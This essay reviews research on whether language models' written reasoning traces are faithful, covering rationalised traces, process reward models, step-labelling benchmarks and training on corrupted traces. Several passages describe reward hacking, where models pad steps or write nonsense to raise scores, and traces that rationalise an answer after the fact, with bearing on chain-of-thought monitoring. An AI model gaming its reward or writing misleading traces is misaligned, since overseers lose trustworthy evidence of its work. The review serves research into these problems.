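# Do a language model's written reasoning steps show how it reasons?

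## What a reasoning trace is and what it could measure

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Given 17 × 6, a model may write that 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, and 60 + 42 is 102, and then answer 102. On hard problems, a trace can run to many pages and include false starts and corrections. Models tend to do better on difficult questions when they write a trace, so developers now train them to write one.

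People use traces in three ways. Developers train models on traces or on scores assigned to them. Evaluators grade the trace as well as the answer. Researchers and safety teams read traces as evidence about the computation that produced the answer.

Much of this work deals with pieces of a trace. A step is one unit of it, such as a sentence or a paragraph. An annotation is a label that a person or a model puts on a step or on the whole trace: "correct", for instance, or "backtracking". A skill label names the kind of reasoning in a step, such as recall or verification, and an elimination record notes which answer options a trace rules out and why. Whether a label measures what its name promises is a question of validity, a term from psychological testing for how far the evidence supports using a measurement for a stated purpose. (Papers on language models often call a logically sound step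 "valid". "Correct" is the less confusing word for that.)

### How a model produces the text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It reads the tokens so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The model generates its reasoning and its answer by the same loop.

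M turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers transform in sequence. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state, and the model's internal numbers in general are called activations. Tokens affect one another only through attention, which *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains in terms of three vectors. A token's query represents the information it needs, its key represents the information it can provide, and its value is the content it contributes. The model blends the values of earlier tokens according to how well their keys match the current token's query, and it stores those keys and values to avoid recomputing them.

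When a model writes the token after "7 × 6 =", it uses internal vectors at every earlier position as well as the words a reader sees there. Those vectors can carry information that never appears in the text, such as a guess at the final answer formed while the model was processing the question. Levy and colleagues add that the model could recompute everything in the stored vectors from the same tokens, so in that sense the text is the only thing that passes from one cycle to the next. But recomputing the vectors requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, so a person can't recover them just by reading the text.

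The paper compares the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. Such a person would do several sums mentally and write only the result, perhaps in a private shorthand. The paper makes the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, where each number depends on all the ones before it. A program could add ten to each number before printing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten whenever it reads the list back. It would work just as well, even though an ordinary reader would find every intermediate number wrong.

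However, a model can do only so much reasoning without writing it down. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model can get information from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a token and then reading it. A long enough series of dependent operations therefore has to go through the trace, which acts as working memory. They also expect people to be able to read most of the trace by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as humans do. That is an observation about current models, and the Catalan program shows why it could fail. The argument also doesn't apply to problems that a model can solve in one pass. A capable model can multiply 17 by 6 without writing anything down, and if it writes out the steps anyway, Korbak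 and colleagues would attribute that to a propensity to reason in writing.

### Where traces come from

The simplest way to get a trace is to show the model worked examples or tell it to think step by step. Korbak and colleagues warn that such a trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

Reinforcement learning on final answers works differently. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a case where the reward covered only the correctness of the answer and the format of the output. Whatever text helped, training reinforced. This leaves the trace free of pressure to look good, which is why Korbak and colleagues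 think it may reveal intentions that a polished answer would hide. It also means that nothing in the reward keeps the text readable or true. (Some developers add a process reward model, a second model trained to score each step.)

A developer can also train one model to imitate another's traces, as DeepSeek did when it trained its smaller R1-Distill models on text from its larger R1. Models trained by imitation pick up habits as well as skill. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on traces written by a program, and when those traces contained unnecessary steps, the models wrote unnecessary steps too. Such models may therefore write short solutions without unnecessary steps because their training data did, although earlier researchers had taken these solutions as a sign that the models plan ahead.

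Finally, a model can write the explanation after the answer is known. The clearest example is a step in *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), a method for training a model on its own traces. In each round, the model attempts every question in a training set, and the original model is then trained on the traces that end in the right answer. The model learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step they call rationalisation. For each failed question, the prompt includes the correct answer, and the model writes a trace that leads to it. The trace then goes into the training data without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided. One of the paper's questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and according to the accompanying trace, the answer should be the place where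 grocery items go before checkout. In the paper's notation, an ordinary trace r comes from the distribution p(r | x), which depends only on the question x, while a rationalised one comes from p(r | x, y), which also depends on the answer y.

Training on rationalised traces improved accuracy on at least some tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 60.0% when trained to give answers directly, 68.8% with STaR but no rationalisation, and 72.5% with both. Rationalisation made little difference on grade-school maths problems, where the model scored 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it. Rationalised traces are necessarily inaccurate records of how the model reached the answer, because the answer was in the prompt. It is less clear what this implies for the traces that the finished model writes without being given the answer. The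 model learned partly from traces that reasoned backward from a known answer, but this alone does not mean that it reasons backward itself.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

A step is correct if it is true or follows from what came before, whether or not the model used it to reach its answer. A trace is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects the information and process the model used to reach its answer.

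In the multiplication example, suppose a model has stored 17 × 6 = 102 as a single fact and has settled on 102 before it writes anything. It then writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, 60 + 42 = 102". Every step is correct, but the trace is unfaithful because it is a post-hoc rationalisation. Now suppose a model does split the problem up but gets one product wrong. It writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, 60 + 48 = 108" and answers 108 because of the 48. This trace is wrong but faithful, which makes it much more useful than the first for debugging the model.

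A reasoning trace needs to be faithful only when it is used as evidence about the model's computation. A trace used for training needs to improve the model that learns from it, and STaR's rationalised traces did that without being faithful. A trace used for grading needs to have correct steps.

A model can give the right answer after an incorrect trace. Puduppully and colleagues tested for this with iGSM, a set of synthetic school maths problems. The problem generator records which quantities each step should use, so they could check the traces mechanically. They trained models only on correct traces. On problems of familiar length, right answers and correct traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with an incorrect trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic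 and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities, an error a quick reader would miss.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations its standard form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which covers language systems in general and was written before chain-of-thought prompting became common. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. For example, crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's traces to explanations written by humans. This result reflects how the traces read and, as Zelikman and colleagues suggest, how poor the human explanations were.

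An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights show nothing about how the model decides. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation simplifies and will differ from the model in some cases. They find it more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Nobody has settled how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

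Psychologists debated a similar question about people decades ago. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people could not report something that had influenced their behaviour. In one, participants afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing a calm heartbeat they believed was their own. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but reported no less fear. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by picking a plausible cause, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what the experimenter asks for. People who think aloud while working can report what they are attending to at that moment. They go wrong when asked for information they never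 attended to, because they have to infer it.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence suggests that people's words match their thoughts less reliably than Amii's popular explainer *Unreliable narrators* (2026) assumes. The explainer says we can safely assume a match in most circumstances with people, but not with language models. Ericsson and Simon advise that anyone who uses verbal reports as data needs at least a rough theory of how the subject produces them, and this carries over better to models. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) applies the same logic to models and treats a trace as a claim to check against outside criteria.

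### What can support a label

Four kinds of evidence can support a label on a trace: agreement between annotators, prediction of results, intervention on the trace, and a match with the model's internal states.

Agreement is the easiest to collect, especially now that one of the annotators is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label or score another model's text. Given the faulty multiplication above, a judge might return "correct, incorrect, correct", since 60 + 48 is 108. A person might mark the last step incorrect because the total is wrong. They would disagree because they follow different rules, not because either was careless.

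Raw agreement flatters annotators when one label is very common, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose a person and a judge label 100 steps, and each marks 90 correct and 10 incorrect. They agree on 85 correct steps and 5 incorrect ones, so pₒ = 0.90. Their expected chance agreement is pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 90%.

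How informative a high kappa is depends on the question the annotators answered. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for whether automatically reworded questions kept their meaning, which annotators can judge by reading the questions. But they can't see from the text whether the model used a particular reasoning step, so two annotators who agree about that may only share the same impression.

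For a label to be predictive, it must also correlate with something measured separately, most obviously whether the final answer is right. Şenol and colleagues scored traces for contradictions between neighbouring steps. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, they found no significant correlation between that score and accuracy or any of their other measures.

Rollouts give a finer measure. A rollout is a fresh continuation, sampled from a chosen point in a trace through to a final answer. The value of a prefix (the trace up to that point) for a given answer is the share of rollouts that reach that answer. If ten rollouts are sampled from the faulty trace after "10 × 6 = 60" and eight end in 102, the prefix has a value of 0.8 for 102. If only three of ten end in 102 when sampled after "7 × 6 = 48", the value is 0.3, so that step lowered the value by 0.5. With ten rollouts, the standard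 error on the 0.8 is about 0.13; with a hundred, it would be 0.04. These values can be used to check whether a step that looks important does affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the consequential steps can be identified from the text alone reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones.

Intervention means changing the trace and watching the answer. Researchers can do this with a model but not with a person thinking aloud because, as Amii notes, a model restarted on an edited trace cannot tell the edited text from its own. Suppose a researcher changes 42 to 48 in the correct multiplication. If the answer moves from 102 to 108, the model was using that step. If the answer stays at 102, the model may not have used the step, or it may have noticed the error and redone the sum, and the result alone does not show which. How much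 the answer changes also matters. In the disguised Catalan sequence, altering a number would change the result, but not to the value expected from an ordinary reading.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from the model's hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from them. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the state is (0.8, −0.2) and a probe trained to detect whether the model will answer 102 has weights (2, 1) and an offset of −0.5. The score is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, which the standard logistic function turns into a probability of 0.71. If the probe gives a high probability before the first step appears, the written derivation probably came after the decision. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across nine models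 and seven benchmarks. The model's internal commitment to an answer and the answer's arrival in the text lined up on 61.9% of steps. Probes show that information is present in the hidden states, but this does not prove that the model used it.

### The case for using traces anyway

Although traces can mislead in many ways, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging models by their answers alone. It defines reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what has turned up so far. A single pass through a model has a fixed depth, so it cannot carry out a search of arbitrary length, but a model that writes down intermediate results can continue for as long as the problem requires. Final answers do not show whether a model worked something out or remembered it. Most outside researchers also have no access to the activations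 of the leading models, so the trace is the only part of the process they can inspect.

Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful. They propose that researchers measure and improve faithfulness, and that anyone who offers a trace as evidence test it and report the result. They grade claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At Level 0, researchers report only answers. At Level 1, they show traces without testing them. At Level 2, they check the steps and report the step validity rate (the share of correct steps, averaged over traces) and the verified solution rate (the share of traces with no incorrect step). For the two multiplication traces above, one with three correct steps out of three and the other with two out of three, these rates are 0.83 and 0.5. A further measure, the intervention faithfulness rate, is the share of deliberate edits that change the answer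 as expected. If four out of five edits do so, the rate is 0.8.

The argument from depth is sound, but it shows only that some problems require writing, not that the writing means what a reader takes it to mean. Levy and colleagues' whiteboard is a reminder that it might not. The grading also has an odd gap, because Level 2, the highest, requires correct steps but the intervention test is only recommended "whenever feasible". By the paper's own account, a correct trace may have had no causal part in the answer. Level 2 is probably enough to support a claim that a model can produce sound mathematics, but a claim about how the model got its answer also needs the intervention result.

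## Marking each step right or wrong

The simplest way to annotate a step is to mark it right or wrong. Developers collect these labels mainly to train process reward models, which score every step of a new trace. Outcome reward models instead learn only from whether final answers were right, and they give each solution a single score. If a twenty-step solution ends in a wrong answer, step labels show where the mistake is, while an outcome reward model has to infer the location from many other examples.

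### PRM800K

The best-known collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition-level mathematics. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line.

Hired labellers marked the steps. To qualify, they had to label 30 problems that the researchers had already marked, and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. OpenAI mixed more of these problems into the work at random and removed labellers whose quality fell too low. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

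Each step received a positive, negative or neutral label. According to the labelling instructions, a neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The labellers were therefore judging both truth and usefulness. The researchers counted neutral steps as positive in their main results, and counting them as negative changed the final score by less than one percentage point.

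The researchers mostly chose solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. For nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. As a result, only 14% of the solutions end in a correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

The process reward model is itself a language model, which Lightman and colleagues trained to predict the label at the end of each step. To compare whole solutions, they multiplied the step probabilities:

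score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

where pₖ is the predicted probability that step k is correct and K is the number of steps. Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of the correct derivation of 17 × 6 probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The solution scores 0.94. If it gives the version containing "7 × 6 = 48" probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90, that solution scores 0.04. The product slightly favours short solutions. Five steps at 0.98 each score 0.90, but twenty such steps score only 0.67.

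In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model uses this score to pick one. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the selected solution was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. A later survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. Lightman and colleagues also tested both reward models on questions from recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Choosing among 100 solutions, the process reward model got 72.9% right and the outcome reward model got 63.8%. Taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

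That comparison was not quite fair, because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. In a second experiment, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which the large process reward model supplied in place of humans. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. When the large model labelled whole solutions as right or wrong, those labels also worked better than labels from checking the final answer. A final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so some of the advantage of step labels comes from catching those solutions and the rest from locating the error.

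The reward model still missed errors that looked reasonable. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up the same. The reward model accepted a step that counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one per colour. The correct count is ten, because Bob can return either of the two balls he now has in the colour Alice moved.

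### Right answers from faulty steps

Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) had compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* and found almost no difference in final answers. They trained two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One learned to imitate solutions written by people, which is a form of process feedback. The other used the basic STaR loop, in which a model trains on whichever of its own traces reach the right answer. When each model gave the most common of its 96 answers to a problem, the first got 22.3% of the problems wrong and the second 23.5%.

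The traces differed more. Among solutions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on human solutions and 19.8% of those from the model trained on outcomes. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters saw it, the shares are 4.8% and 7.9%, and if one rater is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but gave the correct answer, 12.

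Uesato and colleagues also collected step labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, and the researchers trained a process reward model on these labels. When this model was used to select among the imitating model's solutions, 3.5% of those with right answers contained a faulty step. An outcome reward model did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a reward model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold outside such problems.

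On short, easy problems, a reward model can learn to spot faulty steps without step labels. Lightman and colleagues saw no real conflict between this and their own result. They used harder problems and far more step labels, and in their data a reward model trained with a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as one trained with a large amount of outcome supervision.

### Rollouts in place of people

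Human step labels are expensive, and most later datasets avoid them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with rollouts. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", sampled N rollouts from the end of the step, and checked how many reached the known answer a*. They proposed two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one of the N rollouts reaches a*, otherwise 0

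soft label = (number of rollouts that reach a*) / N

The soft label estimates the value of the prefix for reaching the correct answer. Neither formula includes a check of the step itself.

Suppose a trace for 17 × 6 has reached "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48", and a researcher samples eight rollouts from there. Five add 60 and 48 and answer 108. In the other three, the model rechecks the product, changes it to 42 and answers 102. The soft label is 0.375 because three of the eight rollouts are correct, and the hard label is 1 because at least one is. If the step had read "7 × 6 = 42" and all eight rollouts had reached 102, the hard label would still have been 1, so it doesn't distinguish the two steps. The soft label would have been 1 instead of 0.375, but it depends on the model that writes the rollouts. A stronger model might correct the error in six of eight rollouts, which would give the same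 wrong step a soft label of 0.75.

More rollouts make the hard label worse in this respect. If a model recovers from a wrong step with probability r each time, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.1, this is 34% for four rollouts and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels from four rollouts agreed with theirs 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. The opposite error happens on difficult problems. If a model reaches the right answer only one time in ten even from a correct step, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts will fail and the step will get a 0.

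*SCAN* (2025), a paper on cleaning up rollout labels, describes them as noisy. Some of the noise is sampling error, which more rollouts would reduce. But more rollouts would only measure more precisely how often the model recovers from a step like 7 × 6 = 48, not whether the step is correct.

The labels are still useful. Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on hard labels to reward a 7-billion-parameter model after each step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model instead, it rose to 81.8% and 31.3%. For some purposes, it may even be better to measure a step's promise than its correctness. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that a system searching through unfinished solutions has to estimate how likely each one is to reach a correct answer, which a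 score for the steps so far can miss. Wang and colleagues also made clear what they were measuring by naming their reward model's two labels "has potential" and "no potential".

### Finding the first error

Best-of-N selection is a poor test of whether a reward model recognises correct steps, because it counts only final answers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. Each of its 3,400 items is a problem with a written solution, and the model being tested must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Steps after the first error do not count, because people can reasonably disagree about how to mark them. For example, a solution might find x = 2 where x should be 3, then do valid algebra with the 2.

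Steps on difficult problems proved hard to label, even though the annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could look at reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and the team added a fourth and a fifth if they disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of solutions, most of them because no three annotators agreed. Among the remaining solutions with right answers, the share containing a faulty step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the exact percentages are dated. The increase with difficulty matters more, because it means that checking the final answer is a worse guide to the steps on harder problems, where people would most want such a guide.

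The benchmark reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error (a) and without one (b):

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones, so it penalises a model that approves of everything. One reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average of these two figures is 49.5, while the F1 is 7.7.

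Alibaba's Qwen team then used the benchmark to compare sources of labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with an LLM judge. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K items | F1 on Omni-MATH items |
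|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Human labels gave the best overall result at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, and rollout labels gave the worst. In best-of-8 selection the order was reversed, but the differences were small and none of the three beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach a right answer through a faulty step. A strict reward model marks these solutions down, so it scores lower than a lenient one in best-of-8, where only the answer counts.

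Rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is cleaner. PRM800K covers different solutions by a different model, so some of its lead may not come from its labels. The results by difficulty fit the idea that rollouts measure promise. On grade-school problems, a competent model usually fails only if an earlier step was wrong, so promise and correctness nearly coincide, and rollout labels did best. On Omni-MATH, the reward model trained on rollouts reported errors in almost half of the correct solutions. This would be expected if correct steps in its training data had been marked wrong because the model producing the rollouts couldn't finish the problem.

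Zhang and colleagues found another sign of the same confusion in reward models that other groups had released. In several, including Math-Shepherd's, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these process reward models had partly become outcome reward models. Multiplying step scores also makes little sense when each score is a forecast of the same final result. For reward models trained on rollouts, using only the last score worked better.

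To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest still found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model only prompted to act as a judge, scored 87.9, so by the start of 2025 a capable judge could already beat a specialised reward model at this task.

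Careful step labels still helped in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a method that needs less step labelling. The method beat the Qwen reward model by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but the Qwen model was still the best overall, which the paper attributes to its large-scale step supervision. A reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly. The Qwen labels came from rollouts and a judge model, so good step labels apparently don't have to come from people.

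### Step scores as training rewards

Choosing among finished solutions gives a model little opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors, because the model that wrote the solutions isn't trained on the scores. Reinforcement learning does train it on the scores, so it learns to write whatever scores well. DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model being trained learns to raise its score without reasoning better. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process.

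ProcessBench supports the first two objections. It had to use a language model to divide solutions into comparable steps, and then discarded nearly a third of the solutions. Reasoning models make both problems worse. R1-Zero often writes a false start, then "wait", and goes back to reconsider. A labeller who stops at the first error, as in PRM800K, would ignore everything after a mistake, even if the model later corrected it.

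The objection about reward hacking applies to learned reward models in general, and DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models on reasoning tasks for the same reason. R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct answers and format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is strong evidence that step rewards are unnecessary when answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence that they don't work. DeepSeek acknowledges that process reward models are good at reranking solutions and can help guide a search. It says only that their benefit in large-scale training was small for the extra computation, and gives no figures for that comparison.

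*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes this hacking in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which learned to produce nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Unnecessary steps can raise the reward if training adds up the step scores, since ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each total 9 points. The paper reduced the problem by limiting the reward for each step and by using differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. When these differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so extra steps no longer raise the total.

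A textbook from August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a formula that also removes the incentive to pad. The reward for step t is

rₜ = log q(step t is correct)

where q is the reward model's estimate. A logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra step cannot gain anything. Adding these rewards over a whole trace gives the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions. But the formula does nothing about a step that looks right and is wrong, like the miscounted balls. The textbook warns that a model trained on such scores may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". This is a caution and not an experimental result, though the failure it describes would be harder to notice than gibberish.

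Developers still have a reason to want step rewards. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The advantage Aᵢ determines how strongly training encourages answer i. If all sixteen answers to a hard question are wrong, every reward rᵢ equals the mean, so every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With step rewards, a wrong answer whose steps are mostly right can still score higher than one whose steps are mostly wrong.

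Two methods from 2026 supply such rewards without a separate reward model that could be fooled. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, samples rollouts from each step during training and uses their success rate as the reward. This is Math-Shepherd's soft label, computed afresh. The method also includes a term for the number of steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a step raises the model's own confidence in the correct answer. If ℓₖ is the log-probability of that answer after step k, the reward is

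Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

Suppose the probability of the answer 102 starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3 after a wrong step, returns to 0.5 when the model corrects it, and rises to 0.9 after the last step. The correction gets no reward because it only restores the earlier probability, while the last step gets a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Training uses these rewards to decide which steps to penalise for length. This discourages padding, but it also discourages writing down checks that only confirm what the model already has.

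Both methods reward steps that seem likely to lead to a right answer. Neither tests whether a step is true, so there is no learned judge of correctness for a model to fool. That may work well for a developer who wants more right answers, but anyone who wants to rely on the steps, such as a student or proof-reader, needs to know whether each one is correct, which is what PRM800K was designed to measure.

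### Correctness, promise and use

Neither kind of label shows that the model relied on a step. The earlier model, which has 17 × 6 = 102 stored as a single fact, does not use its written derivation to get the answer. A labeller would still mark every step correct. Every soft label would also be 1, because the model can retrieve the stored answer from any point in the trace, so all rollouts would reach 102.

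Comparing the rollouts with others sampled before the first step would help. Those would also reach 102, so the steps would appear to add nothing. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes a similar comparison with its confidence measure. But a rise in confidence doesn't prove that the model used what the step says either, because the model may have become more confident through computation it did while writing the step, whatever the step says.

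Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is good for safety because it encourages models "to follow a process endorsed by humans". They did not test this, because they never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the step scores. Even if they had, the reward would have depended only on the text, and a model can learn to write steps that humans endorse without computing its answer from them. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that written traces need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in its activations.

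A model probably uses many of its correct steps when a problem is too long to solve in a single pass. But labeling a step correct doesn't show whether the model used it, and in correct responses the wording of the steps is hardly more informative.

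## Training on traces whose steps are wrong or irrelevant

Developers usually try to remove faulty traces before training a model. If a model learns from the content of the steps, training it on wrong or irrelevant steps should make it worse. Several groups have tested this by deliberately damaging traces. Some kinds of damage made little difference, and in one experiment, training on irrelevant traces worked better than training on correct ones.

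### Traces that a program can check

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid of free cells and walls, and the model had to give a route from start to goal. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm.

A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each open cell n a score:

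f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the moves left. In these mazes, h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each turn, A* moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list.

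Suppose the start is (1, 1), the goal is (3, 1), and the start has two free neighbours, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 1 + 3 = 4, so A* explores (2, 1) next. The program prints every operation, so the trace includes "create 2 1 c1 c1" and later "close 2 1 c1 c1", where the last two numbers are g and h. A checker can replay these operations. It rejects any trace that enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list, and any final route that differs from the one the search found.

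The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they learned only from mazes. One trained on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces no loops. Another trained on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, where loops are possible.

On new mazes of the type it had trained on, the Wilson model gave a correct route 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those routes came with a valid trace. For the random-wall model, the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost a fifth of its correct routes came with an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues overstate the Wilson model's result when they describe "a pronounced lack of correlation" between correct routes and valid traces, since nearly all its correct routes on these mazes had valid traces. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the link was weaker on harder mazes. When the search was as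 long as those in training, 87.9% of correct routes had a valid trace. For the longest searches, only 51.8% did, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

### Swapped traces

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each training example still had the correct route, but its trace described a search through a different maze. Models trained this way learned to write a search through some other maze and then give a route through the one in the question. None of their traces passed the checker.

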